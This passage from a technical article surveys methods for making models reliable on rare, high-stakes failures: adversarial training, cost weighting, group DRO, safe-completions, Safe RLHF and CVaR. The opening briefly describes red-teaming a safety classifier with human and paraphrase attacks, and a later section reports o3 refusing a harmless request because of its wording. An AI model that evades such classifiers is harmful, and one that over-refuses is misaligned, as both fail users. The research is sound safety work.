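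Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). The goal was to avoid even one catastrophic failure in use. The researchers used stories in which someone gets injured as a stand-in for catastrophe. They trained a classifier to recognise continuations in which someone gets injured and used it to filter the output of a story-writing model. Then they repeatedly attacked the classifier and trained it on the examples that fooled it. The attacks came from people working unaided, people using software to rewrite passages, and automatic paraphrases of earlier successful attacks.

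Adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary stories, although a large weight on unusual cases could easily have reduced accuracy elsewhere. But the training covers only failures that the search can find, and Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. They give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No search could find an input that produces a given hash, although the probability of that hash is easy to calculate.

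Newer work on driving tries to make the search more selective and realistic. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a driving agent against an adversary that can interfere only a limited number of times, so the adversary learns to pick the most dangerous moments. Because this produces few examples of attacks, they store these separately from ordinary driving and train on both, so that the ordinary experience doesn't crowd them out. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches for dangerous traffic but penalises situations that differ too much from normal driving. Without this penalty, a search can waste training on crashes that would never happen on a real road.

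### Who sets the costs?

Importance sampling can correct for a known difference in frequency, but no calculation can supply the consequence weights. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on how much danger it creates for people nearby and how that danger is weighed against the traffic rules. A passenger, a pedestrian and a regulator might well disagree. Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid this judgment, because it is the same as setting every weight to 1.

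The best method for estimating a risk depends partly on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both about equally, their method beat the strongest older one on two of the three models and tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method.

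If the costs are wrong, a model can learn to be cautious in the wrong places. Suppose treating a routine request as a crisis costs 1 and missing a crisis costs $C$. The cheapest policy is to treat a request as a crisis whenever the probability that it is one exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+C}.$$

For $C = 5{,}000$, this threshold is 0.02%. Crises make up 0.1% of the requests in the example, so the model should treat a request as a crisis even with no information about it. If the true value of $C$ is 25, the threshold should be 3.8%, and treating such a request as a crisis does about 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

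Leaving a consequence out of the score can cause similar problems. Autoware.Universe avoided every collision in the test where another vehicle cut in front of it, but it overreacted in 81% of cases. It would get a perfect score on that test if only its own collisions counted, although Liu and colleagues point out that braking too hard can cause the car behind to crash.

With a weight of 5,000, one routine request mislabeled as a crisis counts as much as half of all the other routine requests combined. Before using such a weight, a developer should check the examples with the largest weights by hand and test whether changing the consequence weights changes which model is preferred, as it did at a weight of about 25 in the comparison of models A and B.

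## Does weighting the loss improve the cases that matter?

A developer who has decided how much each kind of error matters can train the model without weights and apply the weights afterwards, when its predictions are used to make decisions. This is called ex post weighting. In some experiments it has worked better than weighted training, even when performance was measured with the same weights.

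### Two places to put the costs

Suppose a model gives each chest X-ray a probability $q$ of showing pneumonia, and that a missed case has a loss of 99 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Sending the patient home then has an expected loss of $99q$, and raising the alarm has one of $1-q$. These are equal at the threshold from the previous section, $1/(1+99)$ or 1%, so a doctor should follow up an X-ray that is 98% likely to be clear. The central idea of cost-sensitive learning, according to Elkan (2001) in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is that it can be right to act as if one thing is true when another is more probable.

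The threshold can also change from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. It earns 2% on an honest payment that it approves, and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. It should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15%, and a $1,000 payment above 4%. The bank can use one unweighted model for all of these, and doesn't have to retrain it if its costs change.

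The other place for the costs is the training loss. If pneumonia has a weight of $w$ and the model outputs a probability $p$ for X-rays whose true probability is $q$, the expected loss is

$$-wq\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $wq/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w = 99$ and $q = 1/100$, $p$ is exactly one half. If both models had learned equally well, a 50% cut-off on the weighted model would therefore lead to the same decisions as a 1% cut-off on the unweighted one, and the hospital could use either.

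Elkan recommended leaving the training data unchanged and accounting for how serious each kind of error is when making the decision. The argument was about the methods of the time. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so giving one class extra weight changes only the estimate of how common it is. Decision trees also grow in much the same way regardless of class balance. But the classes in a neural network share parameters, so weighting one class could change what the network learns about all of them.

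### Why weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. The weights ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, they had a large effect on how many test photographs a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship left. On a typical test photograph, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Among models with the same weights and different random starting points, 78% agreed. (The first figure comes from majority votes over nine models each, which removes some of the noise, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

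A small example shows how this happens. Put one crisis message at position 1 on a line and one routine message at −1. The model's score for "crisis" at position $x$ is $s(x-b)$, where $b$ is the boundary between the two answers and $s$ is how steeply the score rises. Once a model gets both messages right by a good margin, the usual logarithmic loss is close to an exponential. With a weight of $w$ on the crisis, the total is about

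$$w\,e^{-s(1-b)} + e^{-s(1+b)}.$$

For a given $s$, the best boundary is

$$b = -\frac{\ln w}{2s}.$$

With a weight of 99, the boundary is at about $-2.3/s$. At $s = 5$ this is −0.46, so the model classifies nearly three quarters of the stretch between the two messages as a crisis. At $s = 50$ it is −0.05, almost at the midpoint. Training keeps raising $s$ because a steeper score lowers the loss on both messages, so the effect of the weight gradually disappears.

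Giving a message a weight of 99 is equivalent to including 99 copies of it. On data that a straight line can separate, gradient descent ends up at the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, and adding copies of an example doesn't move that boundary. The effect of oversampling by repetition should therefore fade as the effect of weighting does. Byrd and Lipton did find a lasting effect when they deleted examples of one class, presumably because deletion can remove the examples nearest the boundary.

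In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that a linear model trained on separable data converges to the same boundary under any bounded weights, and gave a similar result for some neural networks. But the convergence is very slow. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

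This matters for fine-tuning, which is usually short. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, its behaviour took over 100 passes to settle. A developer who stops after three or four passes would still see the weights affect the model's behaviour.

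Xu and colleagues show that weights also permanently determine part of the solution when no boundary classifies every example correctly. Ordinary text often makes this impossible because the same words can come from people in very different situations. For example, a vague message about feeling sleepy may come from a tired person or from someone who has taken an overdose, and the weights determine which of the two the model is more likely to predict.

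However, a network can fit even ambiguous labels when the dataset is small. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the photographs, the network could still fit the training set, including the wrong labels, and the weights again had little effect. Weighting a few hundred crisis conversations could likewise have little effect if a large model sees them dozens of times.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls off more slowly, such as 1 divided by the margin. In the small example, the total becomes

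$$\frac{w}{s(1-b)} + \frac{1}{s(1+b)}.$$

Now $s$ divides both terms equally, so it doesn't affect the best choice of $b$. With a weight of 99, the best boundary is −0.82 however steep the score becomes.

They tested this on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data, and on photographs of people with blond or dark hair. With weights, the new loss beat the usual one by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. Weights larger than those needed to correct for frequency worked even better. However, stopping training early helped both losses, and the new one then had a statistically clear advantage only on cats and dogs. Discarding surplus examples from the common groups and using the usual loss was also strongly competitive.

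### Training on the worst group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, training can concentrate on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this method, called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). It replaces the average with

$$\max_g \bar{L}_g,$$

where $\bar{L}_g$ is the mean loss on group $g$.

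The experiments used three datasets in which an easy cue is usually right. In photographs of birds, waterbirds mostly appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In the celebrity photographs that *Gradient Starvation* also used, few blond people are men. In the third dataset, pairs of sentences that contain words such as "never" are usually contradictions. The table gives accuracy on new examples, both on average and for the group with the lowest accuracy. "Strong penalty" means a much larger penalty than usual on the size of the parameters. Both this penalty and stopping training early keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

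| Dataset and training | Unweighted, average | Unweighted, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Birds, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour, usual settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
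| Hair colour, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentences, usual settings | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Sentences, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference for hair colour and almost none for sentences. Networks trained with either objective got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group, which left little room for improvement on the training data. The errors came from poor generalisation. A network can correctly classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still fail on new ones, which the training loss doesn't show.

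When a penalty or an early stop prevents a perfect fit, the network must make some errors, and the training objective affects where they fall. The unweighted networks lost accuracy mainly on the rare group. For birds, the strong penalty cut accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 21.3%, while the average fell by less than two points. Group DRO protected that group, and its average accuracy was at most about three points lower than that of unweighted training under the same limits. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on an unweighted average can sacrifice accuracy on rare cases, because the two networks had the same data and limits and differed only in the objective.

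Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group of birds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This makes training put more weight on small groups, where a low training loss is a less reliable sign of good test accuracy.

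Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Like focal loss, it weights by difficulty rather than harm, so it accounts for stakes only if the developer defines the groups to reflect them.

### When weighted training does worse

The experiments so far compare weighted training with unweighted training, without adjusting the unweighted model's predictions. Autor and colleagues made the comparison that Elkan's advice requires, in which both methods account for how serious each error is.

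They trained a standard image network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single diagnosis or none, and gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class. In another version, they weighted all classes by their rarity. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday images, with the extra weight on the class that was hardest to recognise: cats in one and maple trees in the other. For ex post weighting, they trained the same networks without weights and then converted the predictions with the formula above, extended to many classes:

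$$p_y = \frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_k w_k q_k}.$$

The table shows each version's best test result per run, averaged over five runs. A lower weighted loss is better. The decision score credits correct classifications in proportion to their weight, so higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
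| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training on the weighted loss produced a higher weighted loss than ex post weighting did in all seven settings. In every setting except infiltration, the worst run of ex post weighting beat the best run of weighted training.

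The effect on decisions was much smaller, with no difference for two of the diseases. This makes sense, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves to the other side of the threshold. The score is also noisy for rare diseases. Pneumonia makes up about 0.3% of the training images, and at that rate the test set would contain only about 55 cases.

Ex post weighting works only if somebody applies the weights. For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted network's raw predictions, which did worse on the weighted measures than predictions from weighted training.

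### Does weighting weaken the incentive to learn?

Autor and colleagues explain the result as a problem of incentives. A weighted loss rewards a network for making good use of the information it has, but can reduce the benefit of learning more. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, the best output is already 92% when the true probability is 10%, and 99.9% when the true probability is 90%. The network predicts pneumonia either way, so it gains little from learning to tell the two cases apart.

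Suppose half the X-rays in a group show pneumonia, and a new visual feature would let the network split the group into two halves, one with a 10% probability of pneumonia and the other with 90%. Learning the feature would lower the average unweighted loss on these images by 0.37. With the two weights scaled to average 1, it would lower the weighted loss by only 0.017, about a twentieth as much. Scaling up both weights wouldn't help, because developers would have to lower the learning rate to compensate.

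Near the threshold, however, weighting increases the incentive to learn a feature. If 1% of a group show pneumonia and a feature divides the group into halves with rates of 0.1% and 1.9%, learning it lowers the unweighted loss by 0.0050 and the weighted loss by 0.0057. Weighting therefore moves the incentive away from distinctions that don't affect the decision and towards some that do. That sounds like what a doctor would want, although features that separate 10% from 90% might also help with the harder cases. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities and that weighted training could be better where the early learning is very easy.

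Few of the X-rays show pneumonia, so most of the true probabilities are probably low, which makes incentives alone a less complete explanation. Noise could explain some of the rest. The training set has roughly 64,000 images, about 190 with pneumonia. By the formula for effective sample size in the previous section, a weight of 99 on those 190 reduces the set to the equivalent of about 3,500 equally weighted images. The network also trained on batches of 16, and only about one batch in twenty would contain a case of pneumonia.

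Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that unweighted training should then have won without any adjustment, which it didn't. This objection isn't convincing, because noise affects how well a network learns the probabilities, while the adjustment affects how it uses them. An unweighted network could therefore learn better and still need the adjustment. A third version of the experiment would help to settle this by drawing pneumonia images more often instead of multiplying their loss, which gives the same incentives with much less noise from batch to batch.

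Three of the same researchers had earlier found only small effects when the network had just two classes to distinguish, pneumonia and everything else. They suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, but nobody has shown that the trend holds for that many classes.

### Weighted tokens in air traffic control

An experiment with language models suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied instructions from air traffic controllers to pilots. A model had to list the actions in each instruction and label details such as the aircraft's callsign, altitude and heading (its direction of flight). Forty controllers rated how serious an error in each kind of detail would be. Callsign, altitude and runway received a weight of 1, heading 0.8, radio frequency 0.4, and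 the name of the control unit 0.2.

The main score for an action is a weighted geometric mean,

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the model got detail $i$ right and 0 if not, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. A geometric mean keeps correct minor details from making up for a serious omission. In an instruction that includes a callsign, a heading, a control unit and a frequency, missing the frequency gives a score of 0.15 and missing the heading gives 0.02. An ordinary weighted mean would give 0.83 and 0.67.

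Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,035 examples. One version used the standard loss. The other used a weighted average in which tokens for altitude, heading, callsign and runway counted most. They tested both on 500 other instructions:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Consequence-aware score | Every action and detail right |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, basic prompt | 0.109 | 8.0% |
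| No fine-tuning, rules and examples in the prompt | 0.489 | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning, standard loss | 0.515 | 39.6% |
| Fine-tuning, weighted loss | 0.686 | 58.4% |

The weighted version also scored higher on a conventional measure that counts every kind of detail equally, 0.772 against 0.700. If weighting had only shifted effort from minor details to major ones, this score would probably have stayed level or fallen.

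The general improvement may be partly due to extra training, since the weighted version went through the data three times and the standard version only twice. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 0.171 gain came from the weights. Giving the standard version a third pass would be an easy check.

The largest gain was in headings, where the share labelled correctly rose from 20.8% to 67.7%. Much of this gain could come from learning the format. The test counts a heading as correct only if the model separates "turn left" from "heading two eight zero", and models often put the whole phrase under one label. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B kept the number somewhere in the right place in 74% of cases. Adding a few examples to the prompt, without any training, raised the same strict measure from 21% to 74% on average across four models. Another pass through the data might teach the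 format as well as weighting the loss does.

In a second task, models judged how dangerous a pilot's mistake in repeating an instruction was. Chang and colleagues again weighted the loss, this time giving more weight to serious mistakes, but they didn't train an unweighted version for comparison. Accuracy on the level of risk rose to more than 90% for all three fine-tuned models. Qwen3-8B underestimated the danger in 8.3% of cases, down from 15.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 8.0%, up from 3.1%. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model misjudged the level of risk three quarters of the time, nearly always by overestimating it. Training made it much more accurate but less cautious, despite the extra weight on serious mistakes.

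### Weights on questions and weights on answers

The X-ray and air traffic results conflict less than they seem to. In the air traffic experiment, Chang and colleagues found that weighted training did better than a standard model that hadn't been adjusted for how serious each error is. Autor and colleagues found the same when they made that comparison for pneumonia. Weighted training did worse only than an unweighted model that had been adjusted, which the air traffic experiment didn't include.

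Unfinished training could also explain why weights helped in air traffic control, since two or three passes leave little time for their effect to fade. It doesn't explain the X-ray result. Those networks did best within the first ten passes, when the weights clearly still had an effect, but it was harmful.

It may matter more what the weights apply to. In the X-ray experiments, the weight depended on the right answer, so it pushed the network towards saying "pneumonia" whatever the image showed. Suppose instead that the weight depends only on the question, and is the same for every possible answer. The expected loss is then

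$$-w\sum_y q_y \log p_y,$$

and the best prediction is $p_y = q_y$ for any $w$. Such a weight increases the pressure to learn about important questions without distorting the answers.

Most of the token weights in air traffic control were probably closer to this kind. Once a model has started to write an altitude, the correct digits carry a high weight whether the altitude is 24,000 or 25,000 feet, so the weighting doesn't bias the model towards either. But when the model has to distinguish a heading from a remark about other traffic, the weight depends on the answer, so some distortion returns.

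The same difference applies to a chatbot. If a message says plainly that the writer has taken an overdose, a large weight on that conversation depends only on what the message says. The model can learn the right response more reliably, and the weight doesn't favour one response over another. But suppose two in every hundred people who write that they feel very sleepy have taken an overdose, and only those two conversations have the extra weight. The weight then depends on something that isn't in the message, and training will push the model to respond as though overdoses were much more common than they are.

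### A chatbot has no threshold to adjust

To avoid that distortion in a classifier, Autor and colleagues recommend training without weights and adjusting afterwards. A chatbot has no single number to adjust, because it writes one token after another, usually choosing each at random according to its probability, and a good response to a message about an overdose can take many forms.

Take the vague message with a 2% chance of an overdose, and suppose for simplicity that the model has only two responses, one for tiredness and one for an emergency. With a missed overdose 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so it should always give the emergency response. After unweighted training, it would do so 2% of the time, because it reproduces the proportions in its data. With a weight of 99, the formula gives

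$$\frac{99 \times 0.02}{99 \times 0.02 + 0.98} = 67\%.$$

Weighted training therefore brings the model much closer to the right behaviour, though a third of these people would still get advice about sleep. If the model always chose the more probable response, the weighted version would get every such message right and the unweighted version would get every overdose wrong. Weighting makes a classifier's probabilities less accurate, but that distortion can be useful when no later step accounts for how much harm each error does.

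A developer can restore the threshold by adding a separate classifier that looks for signs of a crisis and sends those conversations to a safer model or a different set of instructions. OpenAI already redirects some sensitive conversations this way. The X-ray results suggest training such a classifier without weighting the loss and flagging any message whose predicted probability of a crisis is above the threshold.

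A 1% threshold needs accurate probabilities around 1%, which are hard to get. The steep scores that make the effect of loss weights fade also push a network's probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the network gives a message a 0.01% chance of being a crisis when the true chance is 5%, a 1% threshold will miss it. For classifiers that rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the right threshold by testing. For a chatbot, this requires enough real crises to test on.

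Elkan's general rule doesn't require a threshold, or even a fixed set of classes. It is to choose the action $i$ with the lowest expected cost,

$$\sum_j P(j \mid x)\,C(i,j),$$

where $P(j \mid x)$ is the probability of situation $j$ given the message $x$, and $C(i,j)$ is the cost of action $i$ in that situation. A developer could apply this to several draft responses. Suppose that tips for better sleep cost nothing if the writer is tired and 99 if they have taken an overdose, so the expected cost is about 2. A response that first asks whether they have taken anything, and then gives the tips, might cost 0.1 if they are tired and 5 if they have taken an overdose. Its expected cost is about 0.2, a tenth as much.

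The second response is better than either a plain answer or a false alarm, but a two-class model can't represent it. Choosing it requires a reasonable estimate of how bad each outcome would be, and a model that generates such a response.

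## Can the reward target severe failures directly?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write such responses, because it scores complete answers instead of single tokens. The score can also reflect how much harm an answer would do. Developers have built severity into the reward, set a separate limit on harm, and trained on the worst outcomes instead of the average.

### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

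Before GPT-5, OpenAI's safety training taught models to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse, so their answers depended too much on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began with "Tell me how".

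For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to safe-completions, which judge the answer instead of the request. Supervised fine-tuning first shows the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ and another scores its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product,

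$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question has a helpfulness of 1. It earns 0 if it contains a severe violation, and 0.5 if it contains a minor one with a safety score of 0.5. A refusal that offers good alternatives might earn 0.6. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but earns almost nothing, so multiplying helpfulness by safety also discourages over-refusal.

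Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, using two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. When it gave an unsafe answer, the harm tended to be less severe. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

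Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third, which was proportionally more than unsafe answers overall.

The experiment supports safe-completions as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from grading severity. The new version also learned from different example responses and earned rewards for indirect help. Training a third version the same way, but with every safety score rounded to 0 or 1, would help separate these effects.

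Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the share of all answers that could have caused this level of harm fell by more than two thirds. But the two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, and any of these could have contributed. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was no safer than the other version on the biological prompts, though it was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

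### The worst violation scores zero

The reward is a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative. The most dangerous answer possible earns 0, the same as a useless one, and the reward doesn't distinguish an answer that could injure one person from one that could help kill thousands.

This matters when a model can't be sure that an answer is safe. Suppose a detailed answer has a probability $p$ of containing a severe violation and otherwise earns 1, while a more cautious answer always earns 0.6. The detailed answer has an expected reward of $1-p$, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 40%. If a severe violation instead cost 5,000 units, the detailed answer would be better only when

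$$(1-p) - 5{,}000\,p > 0.6,$$

which requires $p$ to be below about 1 in 12,500.

Large negative rewards would not fix this under GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each prompt. If a model writes eight answers to a prompt and seven get a reward of 0.6, the eighth gets a normalised score of about −2.6 whether its reward was 0 or −5,000.

### Limiting the average harm

A developer can also treat harm as a limit instead of as part of the reward. Josef Dai and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 under the name Safe RLHF. One model scores the helpfulness $R$ of an answer and another scores its cost $C$, where a cost above 0 means that the answer is unsafe. Training then looks for the highest average helpfulness subject to

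$$\mathbb{E}[C] \leq 0.$$

The language model learns from the combined reward $R - \lambda C$. The algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The developer therefore chooses how much harm to allow, and training finds the weight that achieves it.

But the limit applies only to the average cost. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. They saw the same effect in a model they trained. Its average cost was below the limit, but it gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the prompts, and Safe RLHF's constraint did not make it any safer.

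Peng and colleagues replace the cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so that a very safe answer earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. In the example, the two costs become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. The average can reach zero only when every answer is safe. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \lambda \max(C,0)\right],$$

and $\lambda$ keeps rising, up to a cap, for as long as any sampled answer is unsafe.

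They compared this method, rectified policy optimisation, with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
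| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B was well within its limit but still gave unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of the prompts. The rectified version cut that to less than a tenth. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released.

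However, a higher $\lambda$ doesn't make a rare failure count for much more. For each unsafe answer, the algorithm divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 9$, helpfulness makes up a tenth of the objective for that answer and safety nine tenths, but the answer's total weight stays the same. If only one answer in a thousand is unsafe, it still gets only about a thousandth of the weight across all answers.

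Pandit and colleagues rectify the average cost instead of each answer's cost, penalizing $\max(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0)$ for a limit $d$. They prove that a large enough fixed weight on this penalty keeps the average cost close to the limit without adjusting $\lambda$ during training. But two answers with costs of −10 and 5 would average below a limit of 0 and incur no penalty, so safety compensation returns. They chose the average because they expect a strict limit on every answer to make training brittle.

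### How sure can a developer be that a model meets the limit?

A model can also appear to meet the limit by luck, if the sampled answers happen to be safer than usual. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this in two steps. During training, they require

$$\bar{C} + K s_C \leq \tau,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the sample, $s_C$ is its standard deviation, $K$ is a safety margin that shrinks with more data, and $\tau$ is the limit. They then test the finished model on prompts that they held back. If the upper confidence bound on its average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model at all.

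A developer who sets the permitted error at 10% has at most a 10% chance of getting a model whose true average cost is above the limit. In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, no model exceeded the limit. By the rule of three, 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, so the experiment is just large enough to support the guarantee. In a separate test of five limits on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and the new method met all five, but there was only a single run for each.

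The guarantee still applies to the average cost. Suppose 3,996 of 4,000 test answers have a cost of −5 and four have a cost of 50. The average is −4.95 and the 90% upper confidence bound is −4.91, so the model would easily pass a limit of 0 even though one answer in a thousand is extremely harmful.

### Training on the worst outcomes

A tail objective replaces the average over all outcomes with an average over the worst ones. The most common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. For a reward $Z$ and a fraction $\alpha$,

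$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \leq q_\alpha\right],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the reward that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes from the rest.

Suppose two models each answer ten prompts. Model D scores 9 on eight of them, 2 on the ninth and −14 on the last. Model E scores 5 on eight, 4 on the ninth and 3 on the last.

| Outcomes in the average | Model D | Model E |
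|---|---|---|
| All ten ($\alpha = 1$) | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| The worst two ($\alpha = 0.2$) | −6.0 | 3.5 |
| The worst one ($\alpha = 0.1$) | −14.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary RLHF would favour model D, and CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ would favour model E. CVaR is equivalent to weighting the worst outcomes by $1/\alpha$ and the others by 0, so here the two worst answers each get a weight of 5. Like group DRO, CVaR focuses on whatever scores worst, so it targets harm only if the reward measures harm.

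In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to GPT-2, training it to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. Their algorithm starts by training on every answer in a batch, so the model sees enough good ones to learn from. It then gradually drops the highest-scoring answers until only the worst fraction remains.

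On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The difference is uncertain because scores varied across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. Scores for avoiding toxicity on the hardest prompts rose more consistently, from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the sentiment score also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11.

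But the models also became slightly worse at predicting well-written positive text. When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 in the review task, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. Training on the worst 20% to 40% of answers is also much easier than training on failures that occur once in 10,000 answers.

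### Choosing the size of the tail after training

Different uses require different tails, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input. The model combines five small sets of parameter changes in proportions that depend on $\alpha$, adding about 1% to its parameter count. They trained it with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between.

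The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on prompts about 19 kinds of harm. The scores come from a cost model with the sign reversed, so higher is safer:

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
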